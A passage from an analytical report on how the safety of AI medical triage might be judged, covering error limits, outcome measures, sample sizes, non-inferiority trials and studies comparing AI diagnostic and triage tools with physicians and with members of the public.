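A fixed limit on errors avoids the need to choose a comparator, and several services in which people do the triage have published one. The American limits for ambulance crews deciding which injured patients need a trauma centre are 5% under-triage and up to 35% over-triage. The Dutch limit for under-triage is 10%. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports a systematic review that found under-triage of 14–34% and over-triage of 12–31%. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.5% of 37,174 severely injured people in Ontario went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre, though some of them probably lived too far from one. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation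 in Taipei*, no region-wide trauma system meets either limit on under-triage while keeping over-triage acceptable.

Belgium's out-of-hours telephone line, 1733, has a much looser limit. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues, 2021) counted a protocol as safe if operators under-triaged fewer than 15% of calls. Researchers who reviewed samples of calls found rates of 10% and 11%. GPs who assessed 250 callers in person thought only two, or 0.8%, had needed a higher level of care. But the GPs saw only people whom the operators had sent to them, so their count would miss any caller whom an operator had wrongly told to wait for a routine appointment.

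The Belgian limit is looser than it looks because it is a share of all calls, while the American limit is a share of seriously injured people. If one caller in ten needed urgent care and the operators missed every such caller, under-triage would be 10% of calls and the phone line would still meet the Belgian limit.

The trauma limits, by contrast, could be too strict for AI. Hospitals and ambulance services treat 5% as a goal, and nobody closes a trauma system for exceeding it. If a regulator made the same figure an entry requirement for AI, it would exclude a system that missed 10% of serious injuries, even in a region where crews now miss 30%. Participants in PHTI's workshop compared this with self-driving cars, which people expect to be nearly perfect even though cars that were simply safer than human drivers would already save lives. A ceiling works better for ruling out intolerable performance,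 alongside a comparison with current care. Participants also proposed adjusting such limits over time and tightening them if patients start to come to harm.

### Agreement, accuracy and what happens to patients

The health services researcher Avedis Donabedian divided the quality of care into structure (what a clinic has, such as staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to the patient). For the woman with burning urination and a fever, structure includes whether a physician is on duty. Process includes whether anyone asks about back pain and sends a urine culture. The outcome is whether the infection clears before it does any damage.

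In these terms, a rule that a physician must approve every case is part of the structure. It might improve outcomes, but anyone who defends it on those grounds has to show that it does.

Sumant Ranji, a physician, used Donabedian's scheme to challenge the claim by Emanuel and his coauthors that AI alone will soon give the best care. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve quality by finding processes that go with good outcomes and then measuring those processes. Some of these measures proved to be strongly linked to outcomes, but others spread widely on weak evidence, and many left out things patients care about, such as trust and unintended harm. Ranji argues that studies of AI risk repeating this mistake, since many test separate steps like gathering information or choosing tests, often with simulated patients. Of the five tasks in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as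 the Best Medical Care?*, four are processes, and only managing chronic disease readily suggests an outcome to measure.

Ranji's example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. This is good evidence that a better process need not produce a better outcome. It is weaker evidence about AI working alone, because the clinicians in the trial could ignore the AI's advice. Few physicians have met Ranji's standard themselves. Licensing exams test knowledge, not outcomes, and nobody requires a new physician to show that patients recover faster under their care. The argument supports running trials that measure outcomes before replacing clinicians, as Ranji wants, but it doesn't show that physicians would achieve better outcomes than AI in those trials.

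Outcomes are hard to measure. PHTI's participants also wanted benchmarks based on outcomes, but the workshop report's examples for blood pressure include how reliably patients take their medicine and how accurately the AI adjusts the dose, which are both measures of process. Many infections also clear up after the wrong advice, so a study may need thousands of patients before a real difference in triage quality shows up in their health.

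The definition of a bad outcome can also decide whether care counts as acceptable. Studies of chest pain usually count "major adverse cardiac events", meaning deaths, heart attacks and procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the patients whom physicians sent home had such an event. The rate would have been 0.5% if only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures had counted. Many emergency physicians accept a rate of up to 1%, so the decisions in this study would be acceptable only under the narrower definition.

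Researchers often avoid these difficulties by measuring how often an AI agrees with physicians. This is easy to do and can reveal major faults, but it cannot show that an AI is better than the physicians it is compared with. If a physician correctly judges whether 900 of 1,000 patients need urgent care and misjudges the other 100, a perfect AI would agree with the physician on only the 900, so it would score 90%. An AI that made exactly the same mistakes as the physician would score 100%.

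A score of 90% is also hard to interpret. If the physician was wrong in all 100 disagreements, the AI could be right every time. If the AI was wrong in all of them, and it also shared 100 other mistakes with the physician, it would be right only 80% of the time. Telling these possibilities apart requires other evidence of the correct diagnosis, such as a test result or what happened to the patient later.

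Triage makes the problem worse because it has no agreed right answer. Naved and Luo point out that clinicians would send the same patient to different places, several of which might resolve the patient's complaint. They conclude that a model trained on labels written by people can at best match people. This is a little too strong, since a model trained on the judgements of many physicians may average out their individual errors and beat most of them. But a study that used those physicians' judgements as the answer key would count the improvement as error.

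In *Safety of self-triage by patients using a symptom-checker* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024), 2,543 patients at a hospital in Baden, Switzerland, entered their symptoms into a symptom checker before staff saw them. A first panel of physicians thought the tool had under-triaged 210 of them, or 8.3%. A second panel agreed about only 50 of those. A third panel of five physicians looked for cases in which the advice was likely to have been harmful or life-threatening. A majority found four such cases, but the panel reached a consensus on none. The tool's error rate was therefore 8.3%, 2%, 0.16% or zero, depending on which physicians judged it and how many had to agree.

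### One missed heart attack against many needless visits

Any triage tool can miss fewer emergencies by sending more people to hospital, so the choice between two tools often depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless hospital visit. Suppose that among 10,000 patients with chest pain, tool A misses 10 heart attacks and sends 3,000 people to hospital needlessly, while tool B misses 20 and sends 2,000. Tool A is better if one missed heart attack is worse than 100 needless visits, and tool B is better if it isn't.

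Which patients a tool should send to hospital depends on how much worse a missed heart attack is than a needless visit. Let the harm of a needless visit be 1 and the harm of a missed heart attack be W. If a patient's chance of a heart attack is p, the expected harm is pW if the patient stays home and 1 − p if the patient is sent to hospital. The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + W), so the tool should send everyone whose risk is above that threshold, which is about 2% if W is 50 and about 0.1% if W is 1,000.

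Physicians disagree considerably about where this threshold should be. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) accepts that 1–2% of chest pain patients sent home may have a cardiac event within 30 days. ACEP Now's *How to manage suspected non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* explains that most emergency physicians aim to miss fewer than 1%, but once the risk is as low as 2%, it is doubtful that further testing does more good than harm. Tomaszewski's slides on the same guidance, *ACEP Clinical Policy*, add that some patients would accept 5%.

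Many clinicians want far less risk than that. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 126 people at an emergency medicine conference. Half of them would accept a risk of only 0.01–0.1%, and just 31% were comfortable with ACEP's figure. By the formula above, a clinician who insists on 0.01% treats one missed event as equal to about 10,000 needless visits. Few clinicians would probably hold this view on reflection, especially since most events in one 2013 study that Samuels and colleagues cite were artery procedures, not deaths or heart attacks. Fear of lawsuits probably explains part of this caution, since patients rarely sue over a needless admission, even though hospital visits can harm them through infections and unnecessary procedures.

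Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked 313 Dutch GPs how many missed cases and unnecessary referrals they would accept. For patients without typical symptoms, 70% would accept missing 0.1–1% of cases of heart attack or unstable angina, and three quarters wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each true case. GPs cannot meet both limits by judgement alone. The researchers estimate that missing fewer than 1% of cases would require referring virtually every patient, while keeping to 25–50 unnecessary referrals per true case would mean missing 1–5%. They add that the right ratio cannot be determined scientifically and that people outside medicine should take part in the decision. An AI might reduce both errors by distinguishing better between patients, but its developer would still have to choose a threshold for referral.

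How researchers express a miss rate also affects how bad it seems. In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, GPs assessing chest pain failed to refer 6 of the 32 patients who went on to have a cardiac event, or 19%. But 98.8% of the patients they did not refer had no event, which would meet ACEP's guideline. If an AI had this record, the company selling it could cite the 98.8% and its critics the 19%, and both would be accurate.

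### Limits for subgroups

A good average can hide poor care for some groups. Ambulance crews under-triage up to 51% of seriously injured children, according to Newgard and colleagues, and half of seriously injured older adults in the US receive treatment outside trauma centres. Sax and colleagues' published counts from the Californian emergency departments give under-triage rates of about 4.0% for Black patients, 3.1% for white patients and 4.7% for people taking insulin or certain other diabetes drugs, compared with 3.3% overall.

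People on those diabetes drugs accounted for a tenth of the visits. An AI could cut the overall rate from 3.3% to 3.0% while raising theirs to 8%, and a study that reported only the average would show an improvement. One safeguard is to require that no large group fares worse than it does now. But applying this rule to every small group would block almost any change, because some groups will appear to do worse by chance. Regulators would have to name the groups in advance and make sure studies include enough people from each.

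### Errors of a new kind

People tend to hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a Copenhagen radiology department whose new AI for reading knee X-rays misclassified its first patient. The researchers then asked staff how often errors would be acceptable. The 44 people whose answers they analysed would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test against experts, the AI had erred in 13% of cases and human readers in 10–14%. The AI therefore erred more often than the staff would accept from a machine, but about as often as the people it would replace, some of whom also exceeded the staff's limit for humans.

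Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether people should tolerate an AI that errs as often as a physician but makes different mistakes. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* found that the women interviewed were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, mostly because they thought that to err is human. That seems a poor reason to choose a system that misses more cancers.

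Two of the women had a better reason. They feared that an AI would repeat its mistake, whereas a radiologist having a bad day might miss only a few cancers. An AI's errors can cluster in one kind of patient and accumulate across clinics before anyone notices. Clinics have also built their safety checks around human mistakes. A pharmacist knows to look for a misplaced decimal point in a prescription but may not know what an AI tends to get wrong. These are reasons to search an AI's errors for clusters and design new checks for them, but not to count each error more heavily.

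### How many cases show that a harm is rare

Seeing 250 patients without a serious event does not show that an AI is safe. An AI that seriously harmed 1 patient in 500 would have about a 61% chance of getting through 250 cases without seriously harming anyone.

The standard method is to estimate how high the true rate could be before a record with no serious events would be surprising. If each case independently has a chance p of a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which explains the rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

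| Cases with no serious event | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one event occurs in 30,000 cases, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. Bringing it back down to 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 47,000 cases in total, with no further events.

Meer and colleagues used this method in the Swiss study. They decided in advance to call the symptom checker safe if the upper bound for potentially hazardous under-triage was below 1%. The bound was 0.12% with no such cases among 2,543 patients, and 0.36% when they counted the four cases that a majority of the third panel considered hazardous, so the tool passed either way. But only 118 of the patients were over 80. Even with no hazardous cases among them, the bound for that group alone would be about 2.5%, above the study's 1% limit. The study also excluded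 patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, and about two thirds of the people who attended during recruitment did not take part.

The 3/n rule is even less reassuring when only a few patients are at risk of the error. If 1 patient in 100 has a real emergency, 250 patients will include two or three. An AI that recognised all three could still miss up to 63% of emergencies, by the exact version of the calculation. Deliberately including more emergencies in the test helps, though developers mostly have to use past or simulated cases. The rule also assumes that someone notices every serious event. If reviewers only read transcripts and never find out what happened to the patients, a record with no serious events may only mean that none were apparent in the transcripts.

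### Trials to show that AI is no worse

The 3/n rule tests an AI against a fixed ceiling. Comparing an AI with physicians usually takes a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the AI or to usual care. No trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that would still count as "no worse". They then check whether the results rule out a larger worsening.

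If both groups have the same true event rate p and the margin is δ, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an AI whose true rate is worse by the full margin to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives an AI that is truly as good as physicians a 90% chance of passing. If 2% of patients have a serious event under usual care, a margin of one percentage point requires about 4,100 patients in each group. Halving the margin quadruples that number to about 16,500.

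A one-percentage-point margin would allow the rate to rise from 2% to nearly 3%, or almost 1,000 additional serious events per 100,000 patients. Researchers use similar margins in trials of care delivered by clinicians. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes a trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks in emergency departments. The expected event rate among patients managed as outpatients was 3%, and the margin was 1.5 points, based on clinical judgement and earlier studies. The calculated sample size was 4,260 patients.

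Trials become impractically large when the harm is rare. If usual care leads to 1 avoidable death in 10,000 patients and the margin allows that rate to double, the formula gives about 210,000 patients in each group. No clinic and few countries could run such a trial. A trial can show that common outcomes such as treatment failure are no worse, but evidence about rare deaths will have to come mainly from monitoring after an AI is in wide use.

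Non-inferiority trials are also easier to pass when they are badly run. If half of the patients in the AI group see a physician anyway, the two groups' results will be more alike, and a dangerous AI may look no worse than usual care. This is a particular risk when the AI can refer cases to physicians. Such a trial measures the AI and physicians together and provides little evidence about how the AI would perform alone.

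### Models that change every few months

A service that enrolled 100 patients a day would need 82 days to reach the 8,200 patients required for a one-point margin, and another month to follow up the last of them. A trial with a half-point margin would take about a year, and developers may have replaced the model by then. The Swiss study took even longer. Meer and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2020, but the panels did not finish judging the cases until August 2022.

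PHTI's participants thought it might be infeasible to run a randomised trial of every model, let alone every version. They discussed an alternative in which a regulator or purchaser tests a principle, such as adjusting blood pressure medicine safely. Once a company has validated its method for changing doses, developers of later products that use the same method would only have to show that their products conform to it. This could work for a dosing rule that engineers can isolate and check. It is less convincing for a chatbot's history-taking, because no separate component contains the method and an update could change how the chatbot responds to a vague answer about chest pain.

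A developer can run each new version on thousands of old cases before release, which would catch many new faults. But old transcripts cannot show how a patient would have answered a question that the previous model never asked. Combining the safety records of several versions gives a larger sample but assumes that the changes between them did not affect safety. If they did, 30,000 clean cases spread over six versions may provide only 5,000 for the one in use, which raises its upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

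Comparing each version only with the previous one is even riskier. If each new model's rate of serious events is allowed to be up to half a point higher than its predecessor's, five updates could raise the rate by 2.5 points without any of them failing its test. Each version therefore has to be compared with a fixed standard, such as the results physicians achieved before the AI was introduced.

Monitoring can supply some of the missing numbers if it uses events that hospitals already record. A triage service can count how many patients are admitted to hospital within 24 hours of the service giving them non-urgent advice about the same illness, and compare versions of the AI as cases accumulate. At 10,000 consultations a day, a version would handle 30,000 in three days. The count would miss people who died at home or went to a hospital outside the system, and it would detect a fault only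 after the fault had affected patients.

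## How AI performs on its own in tests of triage and diagnosis

AI working alone has outperformed physicians in most recent tests that gave both the same cases, sometimes by a wide margin. But most of these tests measured diagnosis, and few measured triage, the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. The patients in the test cases were also usually much sicker than, for example, a woman with burning urination and a mild fever.

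### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Peter Brodeur also led the clinic study of AMIE. The paper appeared almost 17 months after OpenAI released o1.

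The researchers took text from each record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and the two physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from AI, scored each list from 0 to 5 against the final diagnosis. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

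| Share of lists scoring 4 or 5 | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's assessment on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, o1 was right or very close for nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients, and only the differences at the first two stages were statistically significant. This is encouraging for triage, where information is scarce. But 76 patients is a small sample, and o1's true rate on arrival could plausibly be from 56% to 78%. The scorers probably weren't swayed by AI's writing style, because the researchers reduced every answer to a plain list of conditions. One scorer said they couldn't tell who had written 84% of the lists, and the other said the same of 94%.

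Even at the first stage, however, o1 was not doing triage. Nobody asked it whether the patient could wait. The text from arrival already included the nurse's urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The text from the later stages included the treating physicians' reasoning, so o1's 81.6% on admission partly reflects what those physicians had already worked out. The comparison was still fair, since the two physicians read the same text, but it doesn't show that o1 could have reached 81.6% without a physician's notes.

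The paper's other five experiments used written cases and a preview version of o1. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using their usual references. Triage depends heavily on identifying "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a clinician must consider early, and the model did less well on these relative to physicians. In a typical case it named 92% of them, not significantly more than physicians did.

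Adam Rodman is one of the paper's senior authors, and he and Andrew Parsons have also argued that clinicians must remain responsible for treatment decisions. He evidently doesn't think an AI's higher score settles the question of oversight.

### Taking the history and ordering the tests

o1 received records that other people had written. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, made their system, MIRA, collect the information itself. MIRA used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and worked inside a simulated hospital computer system. It could choose from more than 85,000 actions, including blood tests, scans, prescriptions and admission to hospital. A second AI played the patient, answering from the history in a real patient's record. If MIRA ordered a test, the system returned the result from that record, or "N/A" if the hospital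 had never done the test.

The 574 records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Each patient had one of eight conditions, and almost half had appendicitis or gallbladder inflammation. Another 49 patients had urinary tract infections, though all were ill enough to be admitted.

Physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and tools as MIRA. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of trainees and specialists, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

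According to the peer review file published by *Nature*, Ferber and colleagues chose cases using both the first emergency diagnosis and the diagnosis at discharge, to exclude patients who had entered hospital under a completely different working diagnosis. This made the answer key more reliable, but it also removed many of the patients whose symptoms had misled the original physicians, for whom a better diagnostician would matter most.

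The file also suggests why the physicians did worse. To check the answer key, another physician read all the initial data for 90 of the cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in every one. The specialists in the test, who had to question a chatbot simulating a patient and order tests through an unfamiliar screen, were right 78.1% of the time. The reviewer had an easier task, with all the results on the page. Still, the specialists probably made most of their errors in gathering information rather than interpreting it. Gathering information is a large part of a physician's job, but physicians don't normally do it by typing questions to a chatbot.

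One referee objected that MIRA's accuracy might simply come from ordering more tests. It ordered 51% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with roughly 28–35% for the physicians. Ferber and colleagues replied that the extra orders were mostly cheap blood tests and did not include scans, which cost more and can expose patients to radiation. MIRA also ordered only about half as many types of blood test as the hospital had ordered.

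In the part of the study closest to triage, MIRA had to decide whether to admit patients or send them home in 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and blood clots in the lungs. It missed no patient who needed admission. But even if all 80 had needed it, the true miss rate could still be almost 4%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of cases). Jakob Kather, who led the research, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and thinks that physicians will always have ultimate responsibility, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

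Microsoft's MAI-DxO also has to ask questions and order tests before diagnosing. It has language models act like a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh the cost of each test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which MAI-DxO solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

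Microsoft had reported a similar result in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), with a score of up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. But those physicians had worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. The 2026 study partly addresses this limitation. Physicians without references solved 22% of the 304 hard cases, Park (2026) reported for the South Korean site iNews24. Textbooks and web searches therefore raised their score by 14 points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

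The physicians were still at a disadvantage on the hard cases, which specialists or teams would normally handle. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, noted that no specialists took part in the comparison. But a generalist is the right comparison for a patient who can see only a generalist. The emergency cases are more relevant to routine care, and the physicians' 47% on them looks oddly low for work that hospitals do every day. Either those cases were harder than "typical" suggests, or the format made physicians perform worse than they would with a patient in the room.

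The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Syzov reported that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel arrangement added further gains. If so, hospitals could expect such systems to become more accurate as developers release new models.

Care often continues after the diagnosis, for example when a urine culture shows that the antibiotic won't work. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Google's AMIE on this kind of work. One component talks to the patient and another writes the management plan. The scenarios ran over several visits and reflected British clinical guidelines. According to Nature Asia, AMIE matched physicians on overall reasoning about management, chose treatments and tests more precisely, and followed guidelines more closely. It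 also did better than physicians on difficult questions about medicines.

Some of AMIE's advantage may depend on the choice of measure, because departures from guidelines lower the score even when they are the justified ones that Parsons and Rodman defend. But many departures are mistakes, and AMIE's consistency would be valuable where the guideline fits the patient.

### Tests that look for harm

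A system can name the right disease and still give dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by scoring recommended actions instead of diagnoses. It started with 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much harm each could do, including the harm of leaving out something the patient needed. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

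For a simple bladder infection, for example, appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Sending the patient to an emergency department or prescribing opioids would count against the AI. Naming the right antibiotic without telling the patient to return if her back began to hurt would be an error of omission.

The 2026 version of the study focused on 20 language models and four medical tools that look up clinical sources before answering. Following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the safest system and 24.6% for the worst. The medical tools did best as a group. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a reader to notice than bad recommendations.

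Even the worst system did better than recommending nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. This matters to patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. Many of the systems also outscored generalist physicians working without AI. The 2.9% figure measures potentially severe errors in cases difficult enough for a physician to ask for help, so it shouldn't be read as the rate at which such a system would injure people. The automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Yet 2.9% is high for a system that nobody checks. At that rate, 10,000 similar consultations would produce 290 answers containing a potentially severe error.

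In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues reported that AI models tended to settle too early on one diagnosis when several were still possible, and concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own, according to M3 Global Research. A model with this fault might decide that the woman has a bladder infection before asking about her back.

This finding and o1's large lead at the stage when least was known about each patient can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Brodeur and colleagues gave full marks if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of five, so a model could score well without being good at deciding which possibilities to rule out next. A physician can use such a list as a prompt for further questions, but an AI working alone has to choose the questions itself.

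The results of direct triage tests are more worrying. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. Nurses in the Californian emergency departments failed to identify about a third of critically ill patients, but the cases and definitions were too different for a fair comparison. When Jia and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, it tended to err on the side of caution. A high score for diagnosis therefore does not guarantee safe triage, and a regulator would need to test the specific product patients will use.

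### How far the results carry over to routine care

Tests on hard cases probably underestimate how well AI can name common diseases, since a system that can identify a rare tumour should have little trouble with a bladder infection. But much of routine care consists of picking out the few dangerous cases among many harmless ones, and a test that includes only sick patients cannot measure that. All 76 of Brodeur and colleagues' patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, as were the 574 in the main MIRA test.

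Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who contact a clinic have a dangerous condition. An AI that flagged all 10, but also 10% of the others, would send 99 people to hospital needlessly, yet it would score 100% on a test set containing only the 10. Researchers could detect these false alarms by adding patients whom clinicians had sent home, provided that someone later checked what happened to them. MIRA's 80 admission cases partly addressed this problem, although the researchers had to construct them because the database lacked adequate records for patients who went home.

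Most of these tests also assume that each case has a correct diagnosis that someone eventually found. Diagnoses in primary care often go unconfirmed, as many did in the clinic study of AMIE. A patient with two days of vague stomach pain may recover before anyone learns the cause, and the best advice may be to wait and return if the pain gets worse. A test that rewards only the right diagnosis gives no credit for that advice. Scoring actions, as Wu and colleagues did, is a good way to address this problem because physicians can agree on what to do next without agreeing on a diagnosis.

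Written cases are also tidier than real encounters with patients, because a clinician has already decided which facts to record. In the Boston emergency records, a clinician had also examined the patient. Brodeur and colleagues warn that text leaves out things like how distressed a patient sounds, and that carefully edited cases may overstate how well AI would do with messier information. Wu and colleagues found some support for this worry, as every model's performance fell when they changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated item in the medical history.

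One referee raised a similar objection to MIRA's simulated patient. In response, Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA with versions of the patient that were anxious, convinced they had a far worse disease, in denial about being ill, or hampered by a language barrier. The referee still worried that the patient was a "perfect historian" who described symptoms more clearly than real people do. Ferber and colleagues then audited the simulated patient's answers and tried to trick it into giving away the diagnosis. The referee accepted that it seemed robust, but added that only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation.

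AI is becoming less dependent on written summaries of a case. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested a model on four simulated emergencies using text, sound and medical images, and compared it with an expert emergency physician and more than 14,000 attempts by medical students. The model stabilised the patients and solved complex cases. Someone would still have to examine a real patient, since the simulation supplied the examination findings.

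In Brodeur and colleagues' study, physicians read records and listed diagnoses, which is close to ordinary hospital work, and o1 still beat them. Unfamiliar tools, which may have hurt physicians in the MIRA test, are therefore less likely to explain this result. However, the physicians specialized in internal medicine, and emergency physicians might have done better with the sparse information available when a patient arrives.

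Scoring can also favour AI for reasons unrelated to clinical skill. MIRA recorded 95% of the medicines that patients took at home, while the specialists recorded 12.5%, even with full credit for writing "continue home medications". Ferber and colleagues attribute most of this gap to emergency physicians leaving the task for later, as they often do in real hospitals. The gap therefore doesn't show a difference in competence, though an AI that reliably completes the list could save staff a lot of time.

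A model might also have seen the cases during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing their model's results on journal cases published before and after its training cutoff. The model found the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues kept some cases private, and the systems performed similarly on the private and public cases. Memorisation is harder to rule out for MIRA, because MIMIC-IV was available before GPT-4o's release.

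None of the diagnostic scores comes near the 99.9% accuracy in Emanuel's example of an AI that physicians would make worse. This is not strong evidence against him, since most of the cases were harder than routine ones and several of the models are now old. Newer models will probably score higher, as MAI-DxO's results suggest, but progress may be uneven where it matters for safety. The preview version of o1 clearly beat the older GPT-4 on difficult journal cases, yet it was not significantly better at naming the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

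## What changes when the patients are real

In most of those tests, the AI worked from a finished medical record or questioned a simulated patient. Real patients forget things, mention only the symptom that worries them, and decide for themselves what to do with the advice. Researchers have begun to study AI with real people, in setups that range from no clinician to a clinician who treats the patient and can ignore the AI. AI mostly looks less impressive in these studies than its test scores would suggest, for various reasons, some of which developers could fix.

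### Members of the public alone with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

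The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
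| Chatbot names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. They did worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. Even when tested alone, the chatbots were much weaker at triage than at diagnosis.

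### What patients leave out and what they ignore

Accuracy fell at two stages. On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Fewer than 35% of participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer, so roughly half of those who saw a correct suggestion did not use it.

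Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say. A physician would normally interview the patient at this point, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The woman with burning urination might ask which antibiotic works best for a bladder infection and never mention her fever. A chatbot that only answered her question would miss the possibility of a kidney infection.

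The chatbots also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although they had little to do with the problem. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

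An AI that booked the urgent appointment itself would avoid much of the second loss, because the patient would not have to pick out the right suggestion. It would still act on incomplete information unless it interviewed patients well. Developers can work on interviewing, which is a major focus of AMIE's design.

The study also supports the referee's concern that MIRA's simulated patient described its medical history too well. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI-simulated ones, the share of final answers that included a relevant condition rose to 60.7%. The simulated participants' results also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated participants chose the right level of care either every time or never, while real people varied much more.

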